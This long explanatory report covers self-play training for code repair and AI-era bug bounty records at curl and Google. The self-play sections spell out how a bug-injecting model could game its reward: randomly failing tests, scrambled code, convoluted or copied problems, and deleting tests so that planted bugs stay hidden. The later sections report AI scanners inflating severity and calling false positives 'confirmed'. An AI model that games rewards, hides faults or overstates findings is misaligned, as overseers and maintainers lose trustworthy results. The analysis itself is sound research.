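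Wei and colleagues adapted this reward from *Absolute Zero* (2025), an earlier system in which a model sets itself small Python puzzles. A puzzle may ask for a program's output, for an input that produces a given output, or for the program itself. The system runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output every time. The proposer, which plays the injector's part, earns 1 − s for any puzzle that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. Wei and colleagues start from real repositories because, they argue, a model could learn everything about Python from such puzzles without learning what real software contains.

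### What the training achieved

After 150 training steps, the model's score had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. The measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points, so the 10.4-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same repositories using issues and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than that version throughout training, even though both benchmarks describe faults in ordinary language and its solver had never practised on such descriptions.

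The wording of the prompt strongly affected the bugs. When the instruction was only to introduce bugs, the injector settled on superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These bugs were valid but poor practice for repair, and they gave the weakest results. Instructing the injector to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing removals with bugs made by undoing old fixes worked best.

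The carefully shaped reward mattered much less. Wei and colleagues tried a version that paid +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, ignoring the solver's results, and it did almost as well. They suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the injector what makes a bug hard. *CompassPlay* (2026) points the same way for the reward in Absolute Zero. Training the proposer as well as the solver raised average accuracy on coding tests from 55.0 to 56.9 percent, but on mathematics accuracy went from 48.0 to 47.7 percent. (The solver-only version had a single run, so small differences mean little.)

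A reward that hardly changes the injector's behaviour also puts little pressure on it to find loopholes. The injector's good behaviour over 150 steps is therefore weak evidence about a longer run, or about a model that learns more from the same reward.

### How to earn the best reward and teach nothing

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a much more capable injector could earn its best possible reward indefinitely while the solver learns nothing useful, because the injector writes the problems. In chess or Go, by contrast, the rules are fixed and one player's gain is the other's loss, so long self-play pushes both to improve.

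The simplest way for the injector to earn reward without creating a real bug is to write a test that ignores the code and passes at random. If the test passes 26 percent of the time, the injector earns an average reward of 0.37 per bug, whatever the solver does. There is nothing to repair, but the solver's success rate looks like that of a real bug.

Stricter rules do not easily prevent this. If the system requires a test to give the same result each time it runs on the same code, the injector can write a test that derives its "random" number from the text of the solver's program. The result is then fixed for any one program but unrelated across eight different attempts. If the original code has to pass, the injector can write the test to detect that code and pass it.

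Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before it grades a repair, so planting a randomly failing test there doesn't work. But Wei and colleagues note that the injector could instead put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the codebase so thoroughly that the solver could never find it.

An injector with less freedom could still vary one narrow kind of difficulty. In the paper's example, long multiplication, the injector adds digits whenever the solver improves, until the success rate is back at the target. It could also chain several moderately hard tasks and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver completes each task 70 percent of the time, a chain of four gives a success rate of 24 percent. If the solver improves to 90 percent, a chain of 13 gives about 25 percent. The injector's reward stays near its maximum while the solver keeps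 practising one small skill.

This is a theoretical argument, and Wei and colleagues report no injector that used any of these strategies. They add that even a superintelligent injector might not devise them without information about its own training. Their proposed remedies mostly limit how far the training goes:

- Base the problems on large and varied collections of real code or documents.
- Keep the injector close to its original instructions, and stop before it settles on one narrow kind of problem. It can still learn to pass the checks and to judge difficulty roughly.
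- Do not use self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without continued examples of how people write, because two copies of a model could drift into a private way of communicating.

### Degenerate problems that did appear

Other researchers have seen problem-setters go wrong in training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe the case closest to the random test. They trained a small model to write Python programs and to predict their output. Normally, their system ran each program twice and threw it out if it crashed or gave two different results. With this filter, the model's accuracy rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 percent under all four reward combinations they tried.

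In two of those combinations, the solver was rewarded for matching the program's actual output. It still failed, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on random internal ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects. To check this explanation, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every program has exactly one output. Solvers with the same reward stayed near their starting accuracy of 53 percent, even without the filter.

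In the other two combinations, the solver earned its reward when its 16 answers to a question agreed with one another. Its answers became consistent but inaccurate, and it got worse in the artificial language too. This result is relevant to R-Zero, another system from 2025, in which a challenger sets problems for a solver and both improve together. According to *LongZero* (2026), R-Zero relies on these two models for verification, whereas Absolute Zero runs code. Pu and colleagues did not test R-Zero. In their own experiments, rewarding agreement was safe as long as the filter stayed on, and accuracy still reached 67 percent.

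A developer who watched only the test scores would have had little warning that a leaky filter was doing damage. When the filter let through 5 percent of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy on separate test questions hardly changed. On the training questions, the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65 percent when the filter let through 20 percent of those programs, but it was 0.4 percent when the filter let through 40 percent.

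These experiments show that unpredictable problems can ruin this kind of training. They do not show a proposer deliberately tuning a random result to the success rate that earns it the most reward, which is a hypothetical case in the appendix. Running a program twice would not detect such tuning if the result depended on the solver's own code.

A problem-setter can also keep the success rate low by making problems needlessly complex. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state mathematical theorems and another to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They wanted to solve as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. The problem-setter saw an unsolved target and had to invent a related, easier theorem. When its reward depended only on difficulty, it began to produce long, convoluted statements of the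 form "this or that or that". Over 80 percent of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets, and their conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length.

The checker accepted the theorems because they were true and the proofs were correct. Their number rose, so the solver had more to train on, but it did not solve more targets. Bailey and colleagues then added a Guide, a copy of the starting model that did not learn during the run and that scored each theorem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, the theorems stayed about as simple as the targets, and the estimated long-run share of targets solved was 67.1 percent, against 65.5 percent without it. The difference is modest, since the estimates can vary by about 1.1 points. Even with its convoluted theorems, the version without a Guide did better than training on the targets alone.

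The decline became visible only after about four million attempts and new theorems, in a run much longer than those in earlier studies. One precaution was to leave the problem-setter untrained, but the solver soon mastered everything the problem-setter produced and ran out of useful practice.

### Hard bugs that nobody would write

For software, the best evidence comes from a system much like Self-play SWE-RL but with fewer restrictions on the injector. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let one model make any edit to a short program, provided that the program still ran and failed at least one test. The injector earned its full reward when the solver's success rate was in a middle range. As training went on, the injector's bugs became harder for a fixed solver, as intended. But the success of the solver being trained rose at first on realistic bugs and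 then declined, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited.

A failing test was the system's only standard for a real bug, and every bug met it. But most ways of making a test fail don't resemble the mistakes that people or AI assistants make, and the injector had drifted towards these unrealistic bugs. An owner who rewarded an agent for any fault it could demonstrate, even one unlikely to affect users, would create a similar incentive.

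Choi and colleagues countered the drift with 900 reference bugs. People wrote or edited some of them, and the others were mistakes language models made while trying to write correct code. The injector got an extra reward for making bugs that resembled the reference bugs, and the solver practised on the reference bugs directly. The average repair rate was 25.8 percent before training, 29.1 percent after plain self-play and 36.1 percent with both additions. With only one of the additions, it was 29.5 or 30.9 percent. As few as 50 reference bugs helped, though a developer still has to obtain realistic bugs from somewhere. Self-play SWE-RL gets some of that realism from old fixes in each repository's history.

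Changing the reward can replace one problem with another. *CompassPlay* tested a reward that estimates how useful a new theorem is for training. The reward is higher when training on the new theorem's proof would adjust the solver in a similar direction to training on a known proof of an existing theorem. In the Lean experiments, the problem-setter could see the existing theorem, so the easiest way to score well was to copy it. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible theorems were near copies, many identical except for names. Under a reward based only on difficulty, copying had fallen below 1 percent. Multiplying the new reward by a measure of novelty brought copying below 0.5 percent, and that version also solved the most targets.

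This is a small-scale version of an agent that repeatedly files the same issue under different titles. A novelty requirement stopped it here, but a problem-setter rewarded only for novelty helped the solver less than one trained on difficulty.

### Adding a teacher that does not learn

A low success rate does not show whether a bug is merely hard to repair or impossible. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each bug to a teacher, a separate model that stays unchanged throughout training. If the teacher can repair a bug that the student cannot, the student probably has something to learn from it.

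They first measured how many bugs gave the student nothing to learn from. Their training method compares several attempts at the same bug and reinforces the ones that did better than average, so the student learns nothing from a bug when all its attempts succeed or all fail. Of 63 bugs with four attempts each, the student failed every attempt on 47 and passed every attempt on 3, so 79.4 percent of the bugs provided no training signal. The teacher repaired 17 of the 47 bugs that the student never fixed at least once.

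SWE-growth rewards the injector for a valid bug that the student can learn from in one of two ways. If the student fails all four repair attempts and the teacher succeeds in at least two, the student studies the teacher's repairs. If the student succeeds in some attempts and the teacher succeeds in more, the student continues to learn by trial and error. The injector loses 1 point for an injection that wrecks the program and 0.4 points for a lesser violation of the rules.

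Using a teacher reduces the reward for random failures but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an injector created a bug that passed the checks and made the program fail half the time, no matter which model tried to repair it. Neither the teacher nor the model it is compared with would have a real advantage, but with four attempts each, the teacher would still get the required lead by luck about 35 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single attempt can change whether a bug qualifies. Requiring a larger lead or more consistent results would reduce the effect of luck, but it would also reject some useful bugs.

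The table gives their scores after the final round of the main comparison. TerminalBench tests a wider range of command-line work, which none of the systems had trained on.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Their version of Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| The same, with a teacher's repairs added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

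Most of these scores vary by one or two points between evaluation runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Self-play SWE-RL gained much less here than the 7.8 points Wei and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. This does not contradict the original result, because Liang and colleagues used a different model, only 101 starting issues and far less training.

The injector also changed in the direction of its new reward. After training, the student repaired 24.0 percent of the injector's bugs in all four attempts, up from 8.7 percent, and the teacher repaired 60.0 percent in all four, up from 39.1 percent. The new reward depends on the teacher's success, so it favors bugs that the teacher can fix, but many of those are easy for the student too. The injector gets no reward for such bugs, so some of this shift did not help it. Among bugs that the student repaired only sometimes, the teacher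 did better than the student on all 9, compared with 6 of 10 before training.

### Whether the habit of hiding bugs carries over

An injector practises behaviour that nobody would want from a coding assistant. Self-play SWE-RL prompts it to break working code, remove tests that would expose the damage, and leave no comments that might reveal the bug. It must delete the tests instead of disabling them, since a disabled test is an obvious hint. The same model also learns to repair code, so a company that deployed it would be using a trained injector.

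Neither Wei and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report testing whether such a model plants or conceals faults without being asked. Their benchmarks measure how many tasks a model completes. Both groups warn of a different risk, that people could misuse automated bug injection, and recommend keeping it in isolated environments.

There are reasons to doubt that the behaviour would spread. The model injects bugs only when a prompt explicitly asks for them. When the prompt asks for a repair, training penalises the model if any test still fails, and the system restores the original test files, so the model gains nothing by weakening them. An ordinary request to fix something also resembles the solver's task much more than the injector's.

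However, training in one role affects the other. When Wei and colleagues trained the model only to inject bugs, it got worse at repairing real issues. They did not report whether it also became more careless or more inclined to remove tests. The two roles are harder to separate in long assignments than in simple repairs, because an agent that adds features, edits tests and fixes bugs over several days does parts of both jobs, and no prompt marks where one ends and the other begins.

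Researchers could test this directly by giving the model ordinary maintenance work before self-play, after self-play, and after training on repairs alone, then counting the new faults and deleted tests in each case. They could repeat the work with a reward for every issue closed. Since all models make accidental mistakes, the comparison would need many tasks to detect a small increase.

Developers can avoid part of the risk by training separate models to create bugs and to repair them. Liang and colleagues start the injector and the student from the same model but train them separately, so the student is never rewarded for breaking anything. Bailey and colleagues also keep their problem-setter and solver separate. Choi and colleagues tried both shared and separate models and found that their method helped in both cases, which suggests that a developer could discard the injector after training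 and lose little.

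## Bug bounty records

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The company running it has to work out whether each reported flaw is real, whereas developers using self-play ask for broken code and know they are getting it. Some programmes counted submitted and confirmed reports long before AI tools became common, so their records can show what changed once people could have an AI model write the report.

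The fullest public record comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that phones, cars, game consoles and other devices contain up to 30 billion copies (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

### From report to payment

A bounty programme publishes rules on which software it covers and how much it pays, usually more for more dangerous flaws. A reporter describes a suspected flaw privately, so that criminals cannot exploit it before a fix exists. Someone then has to triage the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could use it and how serious it is.

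curl ran its bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg describes what happened to a report there. The security team consisted of seven experienced maintainers, one of whom usually replied within an hour. They dismissed most reports quickly, moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker and investigated the rest, which could take several people several days. If the flaw was real, they settled its severity with the reporter, wrote a patch and published a CVE, a numbered entry in an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

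Checking a report usually takes longer than writing one, especially when the report is false. The writer only has to describe one way the code might fail. The team can confirm a real flaw by seeing the program crash, but to dismiss a plausible false report, they have to satisfy themselves that the crash can't happen.

AI has made this gap much wider. The slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code produced 3,560 findings for 315 dollars, or about 9 cents each. Contrast Security estimated that reviewing them at half an hour each would cost 128,000 dollars, or about 36 dollars per finding. The half hour is an assumption, and the company may have an interest in making cheap scans look expensive, but even at five minutes per finding,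 the review would cost far more than the scan.

### The first five and a half years

The bounty began in April 2019. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* sorts the first 477 reports by outcome, with one still undecided.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 73 | 15% |
| Real bug, but not a security problem | 92 | 19% |
| Neither | 311 | 65% |

Rewards were roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high. 27 people earned $84,260 for 69 flaws. One of them, Harry Sintonen, found 25 of the flaws and earned more than a third of the money.

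Even before the surge in AI reports, almost two thirds of submissions described no fault in curl. Some people ran an automated scanner and sent in the output. A surprising number complained that the curl website exposed information, although the whole site was already in a public repository. These reports did little harm because the team could usually dismiss them within minutes. Stenberg worried more about long, well-written reports that were wrong, and noted that either a person or an AI could write them.

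### The flood of 2025

In 2025, the confirmation rate, the share of reports that describe a real vulnerability, fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent. People kept reporting real flaws at about the usual pace, but the team had to find them among many more false reports. In April 2025 Stenberg, posting as bagder, put the running totals at 520 reports and 78 confirmed vulnerabilities. When he announced the end of the bounty the following January, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities had reached 87, and the rewards had passed 100,000 dollars. The increase of nine in nine months is close to the earlier monthly average.

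In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of the year's submissions were recognisable as slop, a common word for worthless AI output, and that he suspected AI in many of the others. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At a confirmation rate of 5 percent, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

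One report from May 2025 described a supposed new way to attack curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that web browsers use. According to Brockmeier, it included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he spent far too long on the report because he was still inexperienced with such reports.

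It is hard to tell how many of these reporters were dishonest. Stenberg thought many of them sincerely believed they were helping. But in its notice about the end of the bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Both could be right about different reporters. Someone who forwards a chatbot's answer without checking it may not know it is false, so this is not deliberate gaming. The bounty still made it worthwhile to skip the check, since reporters lost almost nothing if a report was false.

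The bounty also went to the person, not the AI model. These records are therefore evidence about people who use AI to seek bounties, rather than about models learning to invent faults because they were rewarded for it.

The team tried several simpler remedies first. They added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people answered honestly for only three or four reports. Banning reporters achieved little because anyone could open a new account.

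### After the money stopped

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. At the same time, the project left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws through GitHub, which hosts its code. This overlap made the effect of the money much harder to measure.

| Period | Bounty | Platform | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 15% confirmed |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Below 5% confirmed, at more than twice the earlier volume |
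| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer reports, including some slop |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | 15–16% confirmed, at about twice the 2025 volume |

On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. By 12 February, in *Daniel's week*, his weekly email, he reported that submissions had fallen but that it was too early to draw conclusions. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially" and wondered whether the move to GitHub was part of the reason. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so on 1 March it returned to HackerOne without restoring the rewards.

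Reports then increased again, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the confirmation rate at 15 to 16 percent. A larger share of the other reports described real bugs, and almost every reporter had used AI to some extent. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), he wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

### How much the money explains

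After curl stopped paying for reports, it received many more true ones, most likely because AI tools had become much better at finding flaws. Ending the payments could at most explain why there were fewer false reports. If the number of reports doubles and the confirmed share triples, the number of real vulnerabilities rises about sixfold. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, up from the usual twelve or so a year.

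Although the confirmation rate recovered, the number of reports that did not describe a vulnerability increased. In 2025, at least 95 of every 100 reports did not describe one. In the spring of 2026, about 200 reports arrived in the time that 100 had taken in 2025, and roughly 170 of them did not describe a vulnerability. However, more of these now identified ordinary bugs, which were still useful to know about.

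When Stenberg asked about this on the social network Mastodon, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend towards more and better reports. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer. Still, these projects probably didn't all change their payment rules in the same spring.

Money also doesn't fully explain why the flood of reports began, since paying for reports was neither enough to cause a surge nor necessary for one. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the four quarters before curl ended its bounty, their report volume stayed mostly flat or fell slightly, while curl's rose sharply. Nobody knows why curl was different. An audience member at Stenberg's talk told him that their project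 had never had a bounty but had seen such reports increase by 600 percent.

But there is some evidence that the money mattered. False reports fell in February and did not return with HackerOne in March, as they should have if the only reason for the drop was that people could not find the new address. Better models could also explain this, but programmes that paid were still receiving many bad reports that month. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or low in quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason.

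Ending the bounty probably helped keep the worst reports away from curl, but curl's records can't show how much. A programme that stopped paying and changed nothing else would be a better test, particularly if a similar programme kept paying during the same months.

The workload did not ease when the confirmation rate recovered. Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones, at hours to days each according to Stenberg's October slides. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, according to the Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 that about ten new reports were arriving each day. In the first half of 2025, curl had received about two a week.

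### Google kept paying and suspended its programme

Google, by contrast, suspended its open-source bug bounty because of AI vulnerability reports. The programme covered software that Google publishes for anyone to use, such as the programming language Go. It began in August 2022, and rewards ranged from 100 to 31,337 dollars, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

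Google warned in March 2026 of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". According to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, some reports invented problems, with imaginary explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others inflated real coding mistakes, such as a buffer overflow (writing more data into a piece of memory than it can hold), that hardly affected security or were in code that could never run.

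Google responded by ending rewards for some less serious flaws and requiring stronger proof for certain tiers, such as a patch that the project had already accepted or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for testing open-source programs with large amounts of random input. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) opens by claiming that the programme would no longer accept AI-generated reports, but the statement it quotes is narrower.

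These measures were not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself. The company cited "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Reports about the supply chain, the systems that build and distribute the software, can still earn rewards. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

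By October 2026, curl, which did not pay for reports, received mostly accurate ones, while Google's paid programme received mostly invalid ones, although reporters could use the same AI tools for both. This seems to fit the idea that money attracts people who do not check their findings.

The comparison is limited, however, because Google did not publish a confirmation rate and it is unclear whether "not valid" includes real bugs that have no effect on security. If it does, most of curl's reports would also be invalid, since about 85 percent did not describe a vulnerability even after the recovery. Google's programme also covers many projects of varying importance, so a person with an AI tool has far more code to scan.

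### Exaggeration without a bounty

At curl, exaggerated flaws have been a more persistent problem than invented ones. The bounty gave reporters a reason to exaggerate, because a medium flaw earned five times as much as a low one. By the end of the bounty program, the top reward was 10,000 dollars for a critical flaw. Stenberg called this reward a pipe dream and the reason "every report is labeled critical". The team rated three of the first 73 confirmed vulnerabilities as high and none as critical.

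Reporters kept exaggerating after the rewards ended. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that it was "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. He estimated that more than 90 percent of submissions over the last few years were clearly below high severity. Many of the new submissions came from AI models that had combined curl's options in ways no real application was likely to use. Curl did behave unexpectedly in these cases, but the reports described this as a danger to users.

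Some of this is honest error. Stenberg finds that AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, and that people have the same trouble. But reporters may also want something other than money, such as a published CVE, which is a public credit they can show to an employer or a client. In February 2026, someone appealed to Mitre, which runs the CVE catalogue, because the curl team had refused to issue a CVE for an issue they did not consider a vulnerability. The reporter's motive is unknown, but curl had already stopped paying rewards by then.

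The team also has limited options for dealing with trivial reports, because if they refuse a CVE for a real but minor vulnerability, someone else can issue it on appeal. Since 26 October, they have instead asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where other developers can help assess them. More than 50 such reports arrived in under three weeks, according to *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026.

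### Larger rewards and invited reporters

Higher rewards can also attract better work. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) studied Google's main reward programme, which in July 2024 raised its posted rewards by up to 200 percent for the flaws with the greatest impact. Google then received more high-value reports. Some came from experienced researchers who turned to the better-paid flaws, and others from skilled people new to the programme.

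A larger bounty raises the expected payoff of a speculative report, so it should also attract more bad guesses, even if valuable reports increase too. A convincing false report took more effort to write in July 2024 than it did two years later, so a similar bounty increase today could attract many more of them.

Google has had less trouble with cash rewards at events where it chooses the participants. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four invitation-only sessions at which researchers filed about 384 reports and earned about 2.9 million dollars. At the one in Sunnyvale, California, 130 reports earned 1.6 million dollars, or more than 12,000 dollars for each report filed. Google does not say how many were valid, but it is unlikely to have paid that much if most were false. Invited researchers also risk their reputations and future invitations if they file false reports.

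Some programmes have cut back because they were receiving too many real flaws, so a pause in payments doesn't always mean that people have been inventing problems. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that AI was finding flaws faster and that the balance between finding and fixing them had changed. The fund had spent 80 percent of its money on discoveries and 20 percent on repairs. SecurityWeek reports that Google may also lower its payments for individual bugs, but expects its total spending to rise above the 2025 record of $17.1 million.

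### Planted flaws

There does not seem to be a well-documented case of someone planting a security flaw and then collecting a bounty for it. The closest cases involve insiders who cheated in other ways. In 2022 HackerOne dismissed an employee who had copied other people's vulnerability reports and submitted them to the affected companies for a second reward. The flaws were real, and the employee had not caused them.

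Nickolas Sharp, a developer at the network equipment company Ubiquiti, came closer to causing a problem and offering to solve it. In late 2020 he stole confidential data from his employer, then joined the team investigating the theft. Posing as an outside attacker, he demanded almost $2 million to return the data and reveal a supposed back door into the company's systems. This was extortion rather than a bounty claim, and he received a six-year prison sentence in 2023.

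The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that people rarely plant vulnerabilities. A deliberate flaw can look exactly like an accidental one, and the person who plants it can have a friend report it. The programme will then count it as a confirmed vulnerability.

The age of a flaw can show that nobody planted it for a bounty. When the curl team confirm a vulnerability, they work out when it entered the code. One that they confirmed in February 2026 had been there for more than two decades, so it predates the project's bounty, which began in 2019. If a flaw is only a few weeks old when someone reports it, there is more reason to check who wrote the code.

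curl's own maintainers had a small incentive to cheat. The Internet Bug Bounty gave the project a fifth of the money for each flaw, so the people who wrote much of the code and judged the reports also raised funds by confirming vulnerabilities. But the sum was tiny. On total rewards of 84,260 dollars, the project's share comes to at most about 21,000 dollars over five and a half years. The team also rejected most reports and often argued for a lower severity than the reporter wanted, which is the opposite of what this incentive encouraged.

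Outsiders could plant flaws as well, because anyone can propose a change to curl's code. In October 2026 Stenberg noted a steep rise in changes written with AI, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes. Someone who uses AI both to write changes and to search for vulnerabilities could report a flaw from their own earlier contribution, perhaps without realising it. A programme that still pays bounties would then reward them for an induced problem.

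## AI bug finders and coding agents in everyday use

AI companies also scan other people's software without claiming a bounty, and developers use coding agents every day without paying for each fault found. This removes the most obvious motive for inventing or causing problems, but a company that sells AI models still gains publicity from a long list of discoveries, and a model's earlier training may have rewarded it for finding faults.

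### Three scans of curl

In late October 2026 the curl project signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service from Anthropic that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. On 5 November the project received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg reported the maintainers' verdicts on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
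|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The opposite of the truth | 1 |

The maintainers rated all five vulnerabilities low, including the one that the scanner had rated medium.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something wrong, but 36 of those had no real bearing on security. Each exaggeration was small, since a low-severity vulnerability is only one step above an ordinary bug, but it creates work for the maintainers because every vulnerability needs a CVE and a published advisory. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". They also came with programs that reproduced the reported behaviour, so the maintainers could not use a working demonstration to identify the five that mattered.

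The last finding in the table described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. The maintainers noticed the problem and rejected the change, but an agent with permission to apply its own patches might have made it.

The 11 percent confirmation rate is lower than the 15 to 16 percent that curl saw from outside reporters in the spring, but the two are not quite comparable because curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. Some findings that it would once have accepted as vulnerabilities now counted as ordinary bugs. This change also partly explains why the share of ordinary bugs was 80 percent, compared with about 43 percent in reports from earlier in the year.

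The 45 findings also do not include the scanner's best result. In September, before curl had enrolled, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find a flaw in how curl uploads files over HTTP/2. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have used it to run its own code on the user's computer. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity, a rating they had given only two others since 2021, and brought their next release forward by two weeks.

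In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not yet on general release, ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project the results. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives, since they reported behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

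The word "confirmed" came from the model's own report, according to which the AI had checked each candidate by rereading the source code. Rereading the code shows what a program does, but whether the three false positives were vulnerabilities depended on what curl had promised its users. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false. Stenberg complained mainly about the publicity around Mythos. He credited other AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

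In June 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of studying curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. The engineer produced a list of 22 issues, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 12 June. One became a confirmed vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The list gave the issues various degrees of severity and did not present all of them as vulnerabilities, so the confirmation rate was not 1 in 22.

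curl is an unusually hard test. People and programs have searched its code for years, so few serious flaws remain, and even a careful scanner will then produce a high proportion of findings that don't matter. Mozilla had a very different experience with Firefox. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, Anthropic states that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model. A developer who spends time fixing a flaw in its own product has presumably decided that the flaw is real.

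### How Anthropic checked what Mythos found

Anthropic's own searches with Mythos included more checks than the scan that curl received in May. In the procedure described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container without internet access and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws, and ran the program to test them. It then reported either that it had found nothing or a flaw, with steps to reproduce it and a demonstration attack. The researchers pointed each copy of the model at a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

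Most of the flaws described are memory errors, such as buffer overflows. The tool AddressSanitizer detects these while a program runs and stops the program with an error message. This makes a memory error very hard to invent, since the message either appears or doesn't. Anthropic used the same tool with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 Firefox bugs it sent to Mozilla were real.

A crash can still be trivial, so Carlini and colleagues gave each report to another copy of Mythos and asked it to confirm that the bug was "real and interesting". This step was meant to remove flaws that would affect one user in a million. They then sent the most severe findings to professional security contractors, who checked each one before Anthropic told the maintainers.

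The procedure guards best against invented memory errors. It guards less well against inflated problems, because the second copy is the same model and may misjudge severity in the same way as the first. The model could hardly have induced problems in these searches, since it worked on a copy of the code and could not change the original. Some of the flaws were also far older than the model, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

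### What 198 reviews can show

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. By then, contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 percent. Anthropic extrapolated from this agreement to the unreviewed findings.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of findings relied on "just 198 manual reviews". The total was an estimate, but 198 reviews can be enough to estimate a percentage, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to interview every voter. If Anthropic had drawn the reports at random, the rate of agreement for all findings would probably be within about 4 or 5 points of 89 percent.

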